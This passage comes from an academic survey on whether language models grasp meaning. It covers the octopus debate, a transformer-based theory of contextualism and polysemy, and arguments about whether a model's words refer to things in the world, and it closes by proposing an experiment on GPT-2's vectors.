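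The charge that Bender and Koller treat meaning as one thing is only partly fair. They distinguish conventional meaning from intent, and they present their definition as a working one. But they then conclude broadly that models do not learn "meaning", which is more than the octopus story can support.

Sahlgren and Carlsson also object to the use of intentions in the definition. It is unclear whether an intention belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole novel, and speakers are not always the best judges of their own intentions. They add that if recognising intentions were the test, a scripted program that books restaurant tables would understand language better than a model with near-human scores on reading comprehension. Bender and Koller could answer that the program only sorts remarks into a few prepared categories and would fail on almost any remark outside them, so by their definition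 it would understand little.

Sahlgren and Carlsson also argue, correctly, that if intentions affect what people say, a model can learn those effects from the words alone. However, they hold that every kind of meaning must leave an accessible trace in the language, since communication would otherwise be impossible. Their own example contradicts this. Someone may shout "Door!" to teach a child the word or to ask for help, and the listener can tell which from the boxes in the speaker's arms. An intention can be communicated without leaving any trace in the words, which is why Cheng and Cotterell could derive a limit on what can be learned from words alone.

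The two sides agree that a text-only model could not pick out a real bear, and that training on images as well as text is worthwhile. They differ mainly over whether structural knowledge should be called "understanding". Sahlgren and Carlsson expect that question to become redundant once systems behave well enough that people naturally say they understand. This is a reasonable attitude for someone who wants a working system, but it helps less when the vectors are used as measurements. A researcher who relates GPT-2's vectors to a person's voice needs to know which kind of understanding the vectors reflect.

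### A theory of meaning taken from the transformer

In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) assumes that transformers interpret sentences and that their contextualised vectors are the interpretations. Grindrod then asks what theory of word meaning would match how transformers work.

The background is a debate about how far context affects what a sentence says. Suppose a plant's leaves are brown and somebody has painted them green. "The leaves are green" may be true when a decorator says it and false when a botanist does. There are several views of such cases:

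- Minimalists hold that a sentence has a literal meaning that does not depend on the speaker's intentions, even if speakers often convey something else with it.
- Contextualists hold that context can change what any word contributes, including words that don't require it in the way "here" does.
- Radical contextualists add that a word's fixed meaning is the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a sentence says, so context always has to turn it into something else.

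In what Grindrod calls the transformer theory, every word has a standing meaning, its starting vector. Attention modifies this vector in practically every context, whether or not the word requires it, so the theory is contextualist. But the modified vector has the same number of dimensions as the original, so Grindrod concludes, contrary to radical contextualism, that a standing meaning is the right kind of thing to be a word's meaning in context.

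Starting vectors also have recognisable content. The nearest neighbours of "horse" among BERT's starting vectors are "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow". Like minimalism, the theory therefore gives words a standing meaning. It does not give whole sentences a fixed meaning, because the vectors for "Birds fly" change when it follows "London is the capital of England."

The theory also differs from the usual accounts of words with several senses. "Book", for example, can mean a physical object or the story it contains.

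| Account | What a speaker stores for "book" | How a particular use gets its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| List of senses | separate entries for the object and the story | the listener selects an entry |
| Core meaning | one meaning | context may modify it |
| Continuous space | a region of possible meanings, with no special centre | the use falls somewhere in the region |
| Transformer theory | one starting vector | context always moves it to a point in the region |

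The transformer theory allows indefinitely many shades of meaning, unlike a finite list of senses. In some versions of the core-meaning account, the core is one of the senses, so a speaker can use the word with exactly that meaning. But in the transformer theory, the starting vector almost never appears unchanged in a finished interpretation.

Homonyms are the theory's weakest point. BERT's starting vector for "rock" has "stone" and "boulder" among its neighbours, but also "pop" and "punk". Nobody uses "rock" for something halfway between a stone and a kind of music, so this vector is hard to describe as the word's standing meaning. People also process homonyms and polysemous words differently, and a theory that treats both the same way does not explain why. Grindrod acknowledges the problem and suggests that a starting vector might somehow encode that a word has several unrelated meanings.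 Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained classifiers that could identify ambiguous words from their static vectors, but whether this also works for a transformer's starting vectors is an open question.

GPT-2 also fits the theory less well than BERT does. Its vector for a word cannot reflect later words, so any part of the interpretation that depends on them must be somewhere else. GPT-2's first and last vectors have the same number of dimensions, but the last ones mainly serve to predict the next piece of text, so a shared size is weak evidence that two vectors are the same kind of thing. A word that GPT-2 splits into pieces has no single starting vector.

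Grindrod can fall back on a more cautious position, treating transformers as scientific models of an interpreter without assuming that they interpret anything. Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation is comparable, since it showed how segregation could arise from certain preferences without describing any actual city. Treated this way, transformers could still matter to the debate over contextualism. Cappelen and Lepore, two defenders of minimalism, argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. A program that uses language competently even though context changes every word's vector is some evidence that such thorough dependence on context doesn't prevent communication. But the cautious position doesn't support the claim that the vectors themselves are meanings.

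### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Another group of arguments concerns reference, such as whether "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when GPT-2 writes it or is only a string of letters. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) compares two cases. In the first, ants crawling in sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a student who has read that sentence in a short article and knows nothing else about Peano, sends it as a text message. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

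Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantive belief about him is false. If beliefs fixed the reference, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that reference depends on a word's history in a community of speakers. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because he took the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. Their argument runs as follows:

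1. A word refers because of its history in a speech community, and its user needs no particular experience of the thing or substantive beliefs about it.
2. The words in a language model's training text have such histories.
3. If the model belongs to the speech community, the words it produces refer too.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to settle whether a model belongs to the speech community, but they are not convinced by the usual arguments that it does not.

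One such reason is that a speaker may need to intend to use the word as others do. *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that some such intention may be necessary, but add that it must be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have it.

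In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) disputes the first premise instead and argues that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. If that is right, the argument fails whether or not models have intentions.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the examples are all names and words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "beech". "Democracy" and "love" also have histories, but those histories do not lead back to an object that somebody once named. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and it is unclear where a language model is. They also point out that models process subword pieces. OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and the second piece is hardly a word with its own history.

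The point about "here" and "us" is strong and limits the conclusion, but it does not refute the conclusion for names. Koch, who also uses a causal theory in Kripke's tradition, claims only that models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. The point about pieces is weaker, because the output still contains the whole word "motionlessness", even if the model assembled it from pieces.

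Baggio and Murphy are not entirely consistent about names. Early on they call the restricted claim valid, but they later say that neither the models nor their words can refer. Their deeper objection is to the whole approach, because they think that words activate concepts in a speaker's mind and that people communicate because their mental systems overlap enough, without needing a direct link between words and things. Like Westera and Boleda, they cite Strawson for the view that it is people who refer.

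They still want to call a model's false statement false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, it should not be up to each reader to decide whether the sentence has anything to do with Peano. They therefore say that the text is *about* Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, although the model does not refer to him. For checking facts, this gives nearly the same result as Mandelkern and Linzen's view.

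None of this settles what the vectors hold. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a name that refers to Peano, but the photocopier doesn't hold the name's meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal state can refer if learning has selected it for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. On their account, adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

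Even then, reference would not be the same as speaker meaning.

### Definitions and checkable facts

Most of these disputes have one part that depends on how people choose to use a word and another that evidence could affect:

| Dispute | What depends on a definition | What one could check |
|---|---|---|
| Does expression meaning include truth conditions? | whether a convention for using a word is enough to count as its meaning | whether listeners combine word meanings before they consider what the speaker intends |
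| Can a model learn meaning from form? | whether structural knowledge counts as understanding | which tasks remain beyond a model that has learned only from text |
| Is a starting vector a standing meaning? | whether a blend of unrelated meanings can be a word's meaning | whether starting vectors distinguish homonyms from other words |
| Do a model's words refer? | what counts as reference and as belonging to a speech community | whether a model adopts a correction about which tree is a beech |

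The last check would be the least decisive. A model that follows experts' corrections behaves like a member of the community, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such behaviour doesn't show an intention. More data on models will not resolve that part of the dispute without agreement on what an intention is.

The "Jack and Jill" example suggests a more direct experiment on contextualised vectors. Researchers could ask people to write short passages about couples and siblings who get married, and to note privately what they meant. A classifier could then try to recover the notes from GPT-2's vectors for "married", while other people tried to do so from the passages. If the classifier did as well as the readers, the vectors would contain about as much of the writer's meaning as a reader can get from the text. Any gap between the readers' answers and the notes would show how much of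 the meaning the text had left out. The experiment would work the same way however the researchers defined "meaning".
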